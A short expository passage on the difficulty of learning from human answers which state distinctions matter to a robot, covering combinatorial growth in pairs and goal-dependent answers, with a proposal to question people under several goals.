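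Researchers could not ask people about every distinction. The robot's 8 states form 28 pairs, but 20 more lamps would raise that to about 35 trillion. A network would have to generalise from a small sample of answers, and that sample might not include rare distinctions. People's answers may also depend on what they are doing at the time. In Ho and colleagues' mazes, people tended to leave out obstacles that didn't matter to their route, so someone thinking only about how to reach room B might not mention the vase. Researchers could reduce this problem by questioning people under several different goals and keeping every distinction that any of them used, although the robot would then have more states to learn about.
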